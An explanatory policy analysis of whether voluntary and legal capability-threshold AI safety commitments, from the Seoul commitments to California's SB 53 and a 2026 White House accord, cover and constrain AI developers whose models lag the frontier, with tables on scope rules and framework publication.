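# Do capability-threshold safety commitments bind AI developers far behind the frontier?

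## What does a capability-threshold commitment ask of a developer?

A capability-threshold commitment is a promise by an AI developer to take stated precautions once one of its models can do a stated dangerous thing, such as guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. That level of ability is the capability threshold. Companies began publishing such promises in 2023. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced a common set, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, at the AI Seoul Summit. Sixteen companies signed at the time, and four more joined later.

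A hypothetical company signed a capability-threshold commitment in 2024. It trains mid-sized language models and sells them to businesses, and it releases each model well after larger rivals have released something better. It has never reported that a model reached a threshold, so it has never had to act on its promise to add safeguards or stop. The frontier is the capability level of the most advanced models of the day, and this company is a developer behind the frontier because its best model is clearly less capable than those. Whether the commitment has bound the company in any way, or the company has simply never been in a position to break it, depends first on what the company promised.

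### The if-then form

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with the nonprofit METR on capability-threshold commitments in 2023, explained their logic in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. He calls them if-then commitments. If a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will, where necessary, delay deployment or further development until they are. Without the delay clause, a developer could cross the threshold and keep selling the model while it worked on the safeguards.

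Karnofsky works through one such promise in detail. It applies once a model crosses what he calls a tripwire, which is the ability to coach a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance (he suggests more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education but no deep expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get this advice from it. The developer must also secure the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, so well that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them, because anyone who has the weights can remove the restrictions. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even store it.

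Someone has to test whether a model has reached the threshold, and the decisive experiment would involve letting novices build weapons. Developers therefore rely on substitutes, most often question-and-answer tests that are far easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the threshold, but one that passes may or may not be near it. As Karnofsky (2024) points out in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, such tests can therefore reassure only while models are weak. The result also depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out a model's full ability, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Because a test can miss an ability, some developers promise a buffer, meaning that they act when the evidence suggests a threshold is near, without waiting for proof that a model has crossed it.

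The idea came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities and at that time worked under the name ARC Evals. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) lists five things that a good policy should contain:

- limits, meaning the observations that would show it is unsafe to go on;
- the protections that current models need;
- a procedure for evaluation that catches warning signs early;
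- a response, including readiness to pause if protections cannot catch up;
- accountability, so that outsiders can check whether the developer is doing what it promised.

METR wrote the list mainly for developers trying to push the frontier, and offered other developers guidance on much simpler policies. It described the policies as a first step that companies could take on their own, and expected that voluntary promises would not be enough to contain the risks.

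Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the approach. Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. It placed the company's own models at level 2 because they showed early signs of dangerous ability but gave no more practical help than a search engine would. Level 3 applied to models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomous abilities, and its requirements were much stricter. The policy committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay new models whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind had published a comparable document by mid-2024. Anthropic rewrote its policy in February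 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, dropped the pledge to pause.

The if-then form appealed partly because people who disagreed about the danger could accept the same text. Those who expect dangerous capabilities soon can support it because the safeguards would follow soon, while those who expect them late, or never, give up little by agreeing. Karnofsky notes in his Carnegie Endowment primer that for the second group, the commitment might amount to little beyond running evaluations. He was writing about differences of opinion over the field as a whole, but the same point applies to a single developer like the hypothetical company, whose models may take a long time to reach a threshold even if the leaders' models get there quickly.

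### The Seoul commitments

The Seoul commitments extended the if-then form from a handful of leading laboratories to a much wider group. The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (21 May 2024) lists the first sixteen signatories. Nine are American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others are Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu.ai from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025 (MLex, 2025).

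Each signatory committed to publishing a safety framework, a document that sets out its thresholds, tests, safeguards and decision process for severe risks. The deadline was the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025. The original signatories had about nine months, but the four late ones signed the week before the summit.

The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs. Paragraphs I to V concern the management of risk, VI concerns accountability inside the company, and VII and VIII concern openness to outsiders. In summary, the signatories undertake to:

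- I. Assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. They should consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work, along with the results of any suitable outside evaluations.
- II. Set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless mitigated, explain how they chose them, and check whether a model has crossed one. This includes monitoring how close a model has come.
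- III. Describe how they will choose and apply the safeguards that keep risks within the thresholds, including protection for unreleased model weights.
- IV. Lay down in advance what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold. They continue only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below it. In the extreme case, where no safeguard can achieve that, they do not develop or deploy the model at all.
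- V. Keep investing in their ability to do all of the above, and take account of new standards and research.
- VI. Adhere to paragraphs I to V, with internal governance, assigned responsibilities and enough resources.
- VII. Tell the public how they are implementing the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit for society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties such as their home governments, as appropriate.
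- VIII. Explain what part outsiders play, if any, in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it.

Three of these paragraphs make up the if-then promise. Paragraph II states the condition, III describes the safeguards, and IV contains the obligation to stop. A preamble also lists practices not tied to a threshold, including adversarial testing by internal and external teams, investment in cybersecurity, rewards for outsiders who report vulnerabilities, and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do.

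Each signatory chooses its own thresholds and need not define them by capability. It can also use estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the context of deployment, provided that someone can assess whether a model has crossed the threshold. The company itself judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it may change its approach later if it announces the change and gives reasons. The commitments apply only to frontier models, which are defined by comparison with the most advanced models in existence.

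The text includes no penalty and no provision for an inspector. Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments in the UK government press release but said regulation would have to accompany them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the second edition of that report that most efforts to manage these risks were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to turn some practices into legal requirements.

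With so much discretion, companies wrote different promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies published by December 2025. It finds capability thresholds in nine, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Some policies have one element but not another. Naver's, for instance, has conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds by METR's count. A published safety framework may therefore lack part of the if-then promise, so an assessment of any one developer has to begin with its own document.

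### One threshold in plain words

Amazon's framework contains a typical threshold for weapons. A model reaches it when it could teach a non-expert, interactively and at an expert's level, to reliably make and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The teaching must also be materially better than what the person could get from published research or existing tools such as internet search. This improvement is called uplift. Researchers can measure it by giving one group access to the model and another only ordinary tools, then comparing how well they perform a task. Industry practice has converged on this kind of threshold for biological risks, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025).

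Amazon promises not to publicly deploy a model that crosses the capability threshold until appropriate safeguards are in place. METR does not list Amazon among the companies that set conditions for halting development.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) rates models on four levels. A model rates medium if it gives some help to a PhD-level expert working on a known weapon, and Microsoft may release it under its ordinary rules. A model rates high if it gives meaningful uplift to a person with a general scientific education working on a known weapon, or to an expert working on a new one. It then needs further review and safeguards before release. Microsoft promises to pause both development and deployment if it identifies a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

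The choice of baseline affects how easily a model reaches such a threshold. OpenAI's framework, in the passage that METR quotes, measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. Microsoft considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Other developers' later releases do not affect a model's uplift over the 2021 baseline. With a current baseline, the same model may provide less uplift each year, because users could get more of the same help elsewhere.

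### Three meanings of "bind"

Amazon's promise to withhold a dangerous model is a threshold-triggered duty, which applies only once a model reaches a capability threshold. Amazon also promises to evaluate every frontier model before deployment and to publish information about the evaluation at launch. Those are standing duties, which apply regardless of the model's capabilities. Microsoft also takes on a standing duty by promising to rescreen models within its framework's scope at least every six months.

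Since the Seoul commitments are voluntary, "bind" cannot mean here that a court would enforce them. A claim that they bind the hypothetical company could still mean any of the following:

- The commitment covers the developer. The company has signed, and its models are among those to which the text applies.
- A duty is in force. Whatever condition the duty carries has been met, so the company must act on it now.
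- The duty changes what the developer does. The company tests, publishes, spends or waits in a way that it would not have done without the promise.

A company may have signed a commitment whose duty to halt is not in force because none of its models has reached a threshold. A duty may also be in force every day without changing the company's conduct.

That last possibility involves slack, the difference between what a commitment requires and what the developer would have done anyway. Suppose the hypothetical company already ran thorough safety tests on every model because its business customers insisted on seeing the results. If it then promises to run a basic version of those tests, the promise has a lot of slack, and the company can keep it without changing what it does. A rival that had never tested its models would have to hire staff and perhaps postpone releases to keep the same promise.

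Margin is the measured distance between a model's capability and a capability threshold. If a developer set its threshold at 80 percent on some test and its best model scored 30 percent, the margin would be 50 percentage points. Real margins are harder to measure, since most thresholds are verbal descriptions like Amazon's and the available tests only approximate them. A threshold-triggered duty takes effect when the margin reaches zero, or earlier if the developer has promised a buffer.

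A developer that has never tested its models may be far below every capability threshold and still have to change its practices to keep a promise to test. Conversely, a company whose model has crossed a threshold may only be required to install safeguards it would have installed anyway for fear of lawsuits. Testers can estimate how far a model is from a threshold by examining the model, but to estimate how much a commitment changes a company's behavior, an outsider needs evidence of what the company would have done had it never signed.

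## Do the commitments cover developers behind the frontier?

A company can sign a commitment that applies to none of the models it builds. The scope clause determines which models or developers the commitment covers, so it can exclude a developer behind the frontier before anyone compares that developer's models with a capability threshold.

### The Seoul definition of frontier AI

At the end, the Seoul commitments define frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". In the copy AGORA reproduces, the next sentence limits every mention of AI models or systems in the commitments to frontier ones.

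On a strict reading, the commitments require almost nothing of the hypothetical company. Paragraph I covers the assessment of frontier models before deployment, and the company has none because its models do not match the most advanced ones. For the same reason, the thresholds, the safeguards and the promise to stop do not apply to it. If the leading developers improve as fast as the company does, its models will stay outside the definition of a frontier model however capable they become.

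Suppose that 65 points on a test mark a capability threshold for help with weapons, and that the leading model scores 50, 70 and 90 in three successive years while the company's best model scores 30, 50 and 70. In the third year the company has a model above the threshold, which is the situation threshold-triggered duties are meant to address. But the model trails the leader by 20 points, so on the strict reading it is not a frontier model and the Seoul duty to add safeguards does not apply to it. A developer that always lags passes each threshold after the leaders do, and by then the definition of a frontier model has moved up.

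One argument for a definition that moves is that nobody has to amend it as models improve. It also directs effort toward models with new abilities. A third argument is that a weaker model may add little to what a criminal can do if a stronger one is already on sale, but this holds only if the stronger model is just as easy to misuse. If the leading companies have put safeguards on their models and a lagging company has not, the lagging company's model may be the most useful one a criminal can get.

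The definition is also vague. "The most advanced models" could mean the best two or the best twenty. A model might match the leaders in chemistry but trail them in programming, and the definition does not settle whether such a model qualifies. The text does not assign anyone to decide these cases, so each company classifies its own models, as Microsoft does with screening tests.

Even the strict reading leaves a few duties in place. The limit applies only where the commitments mention models and systems, and some of the practices in the preamble mention neither. These include rewarding outsiders who report vulnerabilities and giving users a way to tell whether a picture or recording is AI-generated.

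The main argument against the strict reading is that the sixteen original signatories did not all have a model equal to the best, yet each promised a safety framework by a fixed date, with no explicit condition about the strength of its models. If the definition exempted every company that was behind, the promise would have been pointless for many of them. Lawyers usually avoid interpreting a document in a way that leaves part of it without effect. The Seoul text is not a contract, but the same caution seems reasonable here.

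A defender of the strict reading can point out that, as the commitments are worded, signatories publish the framework to demonstrate that they have developed their frontier models responsibly, so a company without such models has nothing to demonstrate. The defender might add that a framework could still be useful to a company that hopes to catch up, because it would set out in advance what the company will do with its first frontier model. But that is a reason for a lagging company to publish a framework, which is what the other side maintains.

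The most plausible interpretation is that a company must publish a framework, assign responsibilities and explain the role of outsiders whatever it has built. The duties to assess, safeguard or withhold a model apply only to models within the definition. On this interpretation, the hypothetical company had to publish a framework by February 2025, but the Seoul text did not require it to apply that framework to anything it was selling. It could still choose a wider scope in its own framework, and would then be committed to what it wrote there.

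### Two wordings at the White House

The Biden administration had faced the same difficulty a year earlier. In 2023 it obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies in two rounds, and changed the scope clause between rounds. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) quotes both versions and scores the signatories' conduct.

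Seven companies signed in July: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Their commitments covered generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text listed examples of models to beat, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2 and Amazon's Titan. This condition was stricter than the later Seoul one, since a model that only equaled the best would not meet it. The examples include no model from Meta, Microsoft or Inflection, and those three companies had to overtake their rivals before the commitments applied to their models.

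Eight more companies signed in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. For them the clause covered any generative model "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company", so each company's threshold was now its own best model.

The change in wording made a large difference to companies behind the frontier, such as Cohere, but little to the industry leader, whose own best model is also the industry's best. Under the July wording, Cohere could have released a series of increasingly capable models without the commitments covering any of them, as long as GPT-4 stayed ahead. Under the September wording, the commitments covered its next model to outperform its own previous best. Cohere had promised to have people inside and outside the company try to elicit dangerous behavior from such a model, including help with chemical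 or biological weapons, and to report publicly on what the model could and could not do.

The September wording also has gaps. It does not cover the release of a cheaper or smaller model that is weaker than the company's best one. The word "overall" could also exempt a model that is weaker in general but better at something dangerous. Several September signatories were not primarily model developers. Wang and colleagues observe that some of the commitments, such as stronger protection of model weights, look inappropriate for companies that largely do not develop models. They recommend writing commitments for particular companies or for a particular layer of the AI supply chain.

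In both rounds, the scope clause limited only the commitments that mention particular models. The rest, such as supporting research on risks to society, applied from the day of signing. The signatories intended to keep all eight commitments until regulation covered the same issues. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued later in 2023, has since been rescinded, but according to Wang and colleagues, nobody undid the voluntary commitments.

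The 2024 Seoul text again defined its scope by the industry frontier. For companies that had signed in July 2023, this slightly widened the scope from models that exceed the industry's best to models that at least match it. Cohere and IBM, which had signed in September, made new promises about thresholds and halting, but for a narrower set of models. An IBM model that beat IBM's previous best without matching the industry's leading models would be covered by the commitments IBM signed in 2023 but fall outside the Seoul definition of frontier AI.

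### Compute and revenue tests in law

Legislators have mostly used numbers that a developer can work out for itself. The usual one is training compute, the total amount of calculation that goes into making a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single step of arithmetic such as multiplying two decimal numbers. (The similar abbreviation FLOP/s measures a computer's speed.) A common estimate for language models is

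training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the short pieces of text it trains on. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. If the hypothetical company trains a 100-billion-parameter model on 50 trillion tokens, it uses about 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

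In the European Union's AI Act, the heaviest duties on general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk". A model belongs in this class if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models, in almost the same way as the Seoul text defines frontier AI. A model that took more than 10^25 FLOP to train is presumed to have such capabilities. Its developer must notify the European Commission, but can try to persuade it that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, and it can revise the threshold.

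Under this presumption, a developer behind the frontier whose model exceeds the EU figure is in scope until the Commission accepts its arguments to the contrary, whereas the Seoul text lets a company decide for itself that its models are too weak to count. While it is in scope, the developer must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

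The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter, which includes a commitment to write a safety framework, applies only to models with systemic risk. A developer with no such models could sign the Code without taking on any duty under the chapter. A developer that has such a model but declines to sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance by other means.

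California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, sets a compute threshold ten times as high. A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases such a model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these larger companies have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which must include thresholds for catastrophic capabilities.

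SB 53 also penalizes large frontier developers that do not comply with their own published frameworks. The civil penalty is up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. If a company's framework includes a duty to halt deployment, that duty therefore has legal force, at least until the company revises the framework. A smaller developer, or one that uses less compute, could publish the same commitment and face no penalty under this law for ignoring it.

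New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, follows California's compute and revenue tests. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) lists Illinois as another state with a framework that SB 53 inspired. The paper also treats which companies such rules should cover as a choice California still has to make in implementing the law, so coverage may change.

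A compute threshold has the advantage that developers can predict before training whether they will exceed it, but compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods produce more capability from the same compute, and a company can gain some of a stronger model's ability with little compute by training on that model's outputs. The hypothetical company might therefore pass a capability threshold without approaching 10^26 operations. Conversely, as chips become cheaper, developers may use more than 10^26 operations to train models that are well behind the best.

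### Coverage by official decision or by signature

In the United States, two federal arrangements of 2026 use other methods. An executive order in June introduced the "covered frontier model". According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), federal agencies must develop a classified set of tests for advanced hacking ability and decide what level of it brings a model into the category. The director of the National Security Agency makes the determination in consultation with other officials.

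Whether the commitments cover a developer behind the frontier depends on whether that level is fixed or rises with the best models. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, describes covered models in nearly the words of the Seoul definition, as models that match or exceed today's most advanced ones. If that is accurate, a company is exempt for as long as it lags. If officials have instead chosen a particular level of hacking skill, a company's model is covered once it reaches that level, however far ahead the leaders are by then. Outsiders cannot easily check which is right, because the tests are secret and the administration reportedly completed a voluntary framework for developers of covered models in early August without publishing it.

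The other arrangement depends on companies signing it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, uses the other part of the accord's title, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.

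Their promises do not depend on a capability threshold. As Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) sets them out, companies that train and deploy frontier models should:

- monitor what their models can do, and how they behave, during training and deployment;
- have an internal team check that these controls work;
- have an independent outside auditor check them too;
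- give an independent committee of the board responsibility for overseeing all of this.

Early in December the White House published dates for these steps. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and each company aims to hold a board committee meeting by the same date. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

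A company that did not sign the accord has no obligations under it, however advanced its models. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House lunch where the executives agreed on the text, but neither company signed it, according to The Next Web's *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (2026). Both companies signed the Seoul commitments. The same article reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came up with the idea for the accord and circulated a draft before the lunch, so Meta had a large part in writing terms that apply to it.

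Falling behind would not obviously end the obligation for the six companies that did sign, because a signatory can hire an auditor whatever the rank of its best model. It might argue that its models no longer count as frontier models, and Infosecurity Magazine reports no definition that would settle the point. Making that argument would carry little risk, because the administration announced no means of enforcement and President Trump described the accord only as "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) adds that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form, or had previously promised to. The accord may therefore constrain even companies plainly within its scope only loosely.

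### What the line moves with

If a scope clause is defined relative to the frontier, a developer can keep improving and stay out of scope as long as the leaders improve too. In the invented example above, the company's models scored 30, 50 and 70 while the leaders' scored 50, 70 and 90, and the company was out of scope in all three years. A clause that refers to the developer's own best model would cover the company's second and third models, and its first if that one beat any earlier ones. But it would also impose tests on developers whose models are too weak to be dangerous. A fixed line at 45 points would bring the company into scope in the second year, before its model reached the 65-point threshold in the third. Fixed lines in actual laws are set in compute rather than points, so they could bring the company into scope earlier or later than its capabilities would warrant.

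The table applies each rule to the hypothetical company as it might stand in December 2026. The company trained its newest model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and had revenue of $600 million the previous year. The model is the best it has made but clearly weaker than the industry's leading models. The company sells it in Europe, California and New York. The company signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and did not sign the 2026 accord. For the 2023 White House wordings, the table assumes the company had signed.

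| Rule | What decides coverage | Is the newest model or the company covered? | What would change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The industry's most advanced models | The model is not. The company still owed a framework, on the more plausible reading | Catching up with the leaders |
| White House, July 2023 wording | The industry's most advanced models | No | Overtaking the leaders |
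| White House, September 2023 wording | The company's own best model | Yes | Releasing only models weaker than its best |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Yes, unless the Commission accepts a rebuttal | A successful rebuttal, or a higher figure |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signature, plus a model with systemic risk under the Act | Only if the company signs | Signing |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations; for framework duties, also $500 million in revenue | No, although revenue is above the line | Using more than three times as much compute |
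| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same tests as California | No | The same increase in compute |
| June 2026 executive order | Classified tests of hacking ability | Unknown to the public | A determination by the NSA director |
| September 2026 Joint Commitment | Signature | No | Signing |

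## Which duties apply before any threshold is reached, and have they been kept?

Most of the duties in the Seoul commitments apply before any threshold is reached, so a company behind the frontier has to perform them from the start unless the scope clause exempts its models.

### Standing and threshold-triggered duties

The table sorts the duties in AGORA's copy of the text by whether they apply before a threshold is reached, assuming the signatory's models are in scope. Paragraphs III and IV each contain both kinds of duty, because a company has to describe its safeguards and halting procedure in advance but only has to use them when a model becomes too risky.

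| Duty | Where in the text | When it applies | How a developer far below every threshold could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Opening statement | Standing, with a deadline of February 2025 | Publish nothing, or publish late |
| Assess models before deployment | I | Standing | Release a model without assessing it for severe risks |
| Set thresholds and explain them | II | Standing | Publish a framework with no thresholds |
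| Test models against the thresholds and monitor how close they come | II | Standing | Never run the tests |
| Describe safeguards in advance | III | Standing | Leave them unspecified |
| Apply safeguards that keep risk below the thresholds | III | Threshold-triggered | It cannot, if its tests are right |
| Write a procedure for models that reach a threshold | IV | Standing | Write none |
| Follow that procedure, and withhold the model if safeguards fail | IV | Threshold-triggered | It cannot, if its tests are right |
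| Invest in better tests and safeguards | V | Standing | Spend nothing on them |
| Assign responsibilities and resources | VI | Standing | Give nobody the job |
| Report publicly, and explain the role of outsiders | VII, VIII | Standing | Stay silent |
| Invest in security for unreleased weights | Preamble | Standing | Neglect it |

A developer far behind the frontier meets the two threshold-triggered duties without doing anything, because it has no dangerous model to protect or withhold. The standing duties apply however weak its model is, so it can still break them by failing to test the model or to write a framework.

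The threshold-triggered duties also depend on the standing ones, because a developer can only learn that a model has reached a threshold by setting one and testing against it. Suppose the hypothetical company breaks its promise to set thresholds by never writing one down for help with biological weapons. Then no test result can oblige it to add safeguards, and its record will show no breach of the promise to halt, however capable its models become.

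The standing duties are arguably nearly as easy to keep, because their wording is loose. Companies must assess models during training only "as appropriate" and explain how outsiders take part "if at all", so a company can satisfy paragraph VIII by stating that outsiders take no part. A framework can also be short and set generous thresholds. But if the standing duties were this easy to keep, nearly every signatory should have kept them.

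### Who has published a framework

Publication is the easiest duty to check from outside. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the sixteen original signatories just after the deadline of 10 February 2025. It found that ten of them, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the commitments, and it gave six companies an F. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for digital technology, draws on the same tracker and counts six companies that complied fully, four that complied partly and six that fell short. The Midas Project found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including those that had complied fully, and its highest grade was a B-, for Anthropic.

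Ten months later, twelve of the twenty signatories had a framework in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published documents. All twelve were original signatories except Magic and Nvidia. METR listed six other signatories as having no framework, and put IBM and Samsung in a separate group because they had published something else. The table gives the position of these eight companies as of the latest evidence.

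| Signatory | Signed | What it had published | Position as of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | No framework | December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | No framework | December 2025 |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | No framework | June 2026 |
| Zhipu, now called Z.ai | May 2024 | No framework | June 2026 |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | No framework | December 2025 |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | No framework | December 2025 |
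| IBM | May 2024 | A summary of its existing AI governance practices | December 2025 |
| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | A safety framework for AI that runs on devices | December 2025 |

The June 2026 entries come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of grades from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Any of the other six companies may have published a framework since December 2025.

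Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver all published frameworks although none of them rivals the leading developers, so being behind the frontier does not by itself explain these gaps. Mistral and Zhipu still had not published one nearly sixteen months after the deadline. Unless the strict reading of the scope clause excused them, both companies had a duty to publish and had not met it.

Zhipu has made a second set of promises in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance, and which were updated in July 2025. The signatories promise to assess models before release and to keep testing them afterward. The Future of Life Institute lists Zhipu as a signatory. These duties apply before any threshold is reached, but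 signing the Chinese commitments does not fulfil the Seoul text's requirement to set thresholds.

Chinese regulations already require providers of many public-facing generative AI services to pass a security assessment before launch. A company in Zhipu's position would therefore have done some testing even if it had promised nothing at Seoul. But Zhang and colleagues observe that the rules mainly target harmful content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks, so passing the assessment would not show that a company had run the tests it promised at Seoul.

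Mistral has also signed the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. For a model with systemic risk, the Code requires a framework that is in some ways stricter than the Seoul one. The passage METR quotes requires developers to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. According to Zhang and colleagues, developers must also estimate when they might build a model that passes the highest tier. Both requirements apply while a model is still below a threshold. The second goes beyond the Seoul duty to monitor how close a model is to a threshold, because it requires a forecast that others can later check.

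Mistral has no public framework, but it may have met this requirement privately. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) explains that signatories of the Code supply their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. A private filing would still not keep the Seoul promise, which was to publish a framework.

Whether the Code's safety chapter applies to Mistral depends on its models. On 6 October 2026, Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, its largest model so far. The model has 1 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, meaning that they take part in processing any one token. By the usual estimate, counting only the active parameters, training would pass the EU's line of 10^25 FLOP at about 34 trillion tokens:

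6 × 4.9 × 10^10 × 3.4 × 10^13 ≈ 10^25.

Mistral describes the model as state-of-the-art among open models for work including cybersecurity. It planned to release the weights by the end of the month, and Euronews' *Mistral releases latest AI model for download* (2026) reported a release on 29 October. If Mistral had still not published a framework by then, it had not told the public what level of hacking ability would have led it to withhold the weights.

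### Frameworks without thresholds

Some companies that published a framework left out capability thresholds, on which the if-then promise depends. According to METR's comparison, the frameworks from Naver, Nvidia and Cohere have none. Naver's does set conditions for halting deployment and specifies when the company will evaluate its models. Nvidia's has conditions for halting development, but none for halting deployment and no timetable for evaluations. Cohere's has none of these elements. It deals with malware, child sexual exploitation, unlawful discrimination and insecure code, and promises security for model weights, safeguards on deployment and arrangements for accountability.

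Cohere could still breach its framework by breaking a standing promise, for example by leaving its weights unprotected, but it could not breach an if-then promise because it has not named a capability that would require it to act. Naver's promise to halt is harder to classify. If a company decides case by case whether a risk is too high, it breaks its promise only when it releases a model against its own judgment. An outsider could not detect this without seeing the company's internal assessment.

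Publishing a framework without thresholds may breach the Seoul commitments, since paragraph II requires signatories to set them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia could argue that the Seoul text allows other kinds of thresholds. But someone should still be able to assess whether a model has crossed them, and a company's general statement that it will manage serious risks does not make that possible.

Even a framework with written thresholds may be impossible to breach. Magic, a developer of coding models, gives illustrative capability levels and commits to developing detailed tests before it deploys what it calls frontier coding models. Until it deploys one, it can keep that promise without having any tests. xAI has numerical thresholds, and METR counts it among the companies with conditions for halting deployment. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless concludes that no procedure at xAI connects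 crossing a threshold to a decision about deployment, and calls the thresholds effectively non-binding. METR recorded whether a framework contains each element, while the institute's reviewers judged whether the elements would work.

### How much the companies promise

Stelling and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the content of the same twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. The totals range from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice from the twelve frameworks for each criterion would score 54 percent.

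Several of the weakest results were on standing duties. No company reached 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies scored near zero on plans to look for risks not yet identified. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit.

The gap between the median and the best available practice was widest in governance, at 20 percent against 75 percent. A weak model is also least of an excuse in this area, because a developer can appoint a risk officer or decide who can veto a release without having a dangerous model, and it can copy such arrangements from other industries.

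The score reflects how much a company has promised, so Cohere could keep every promise in a framework that scored 8 percent, and a high score would be no evidence of good conduct. Stelling and colleagues list the possible gap between documents and practice as a limitation. They also find that vague wording often makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept a commitment. Their median leaves out the eight signatories with no comparable framework, so it overstates how much the group as a whole has promised.

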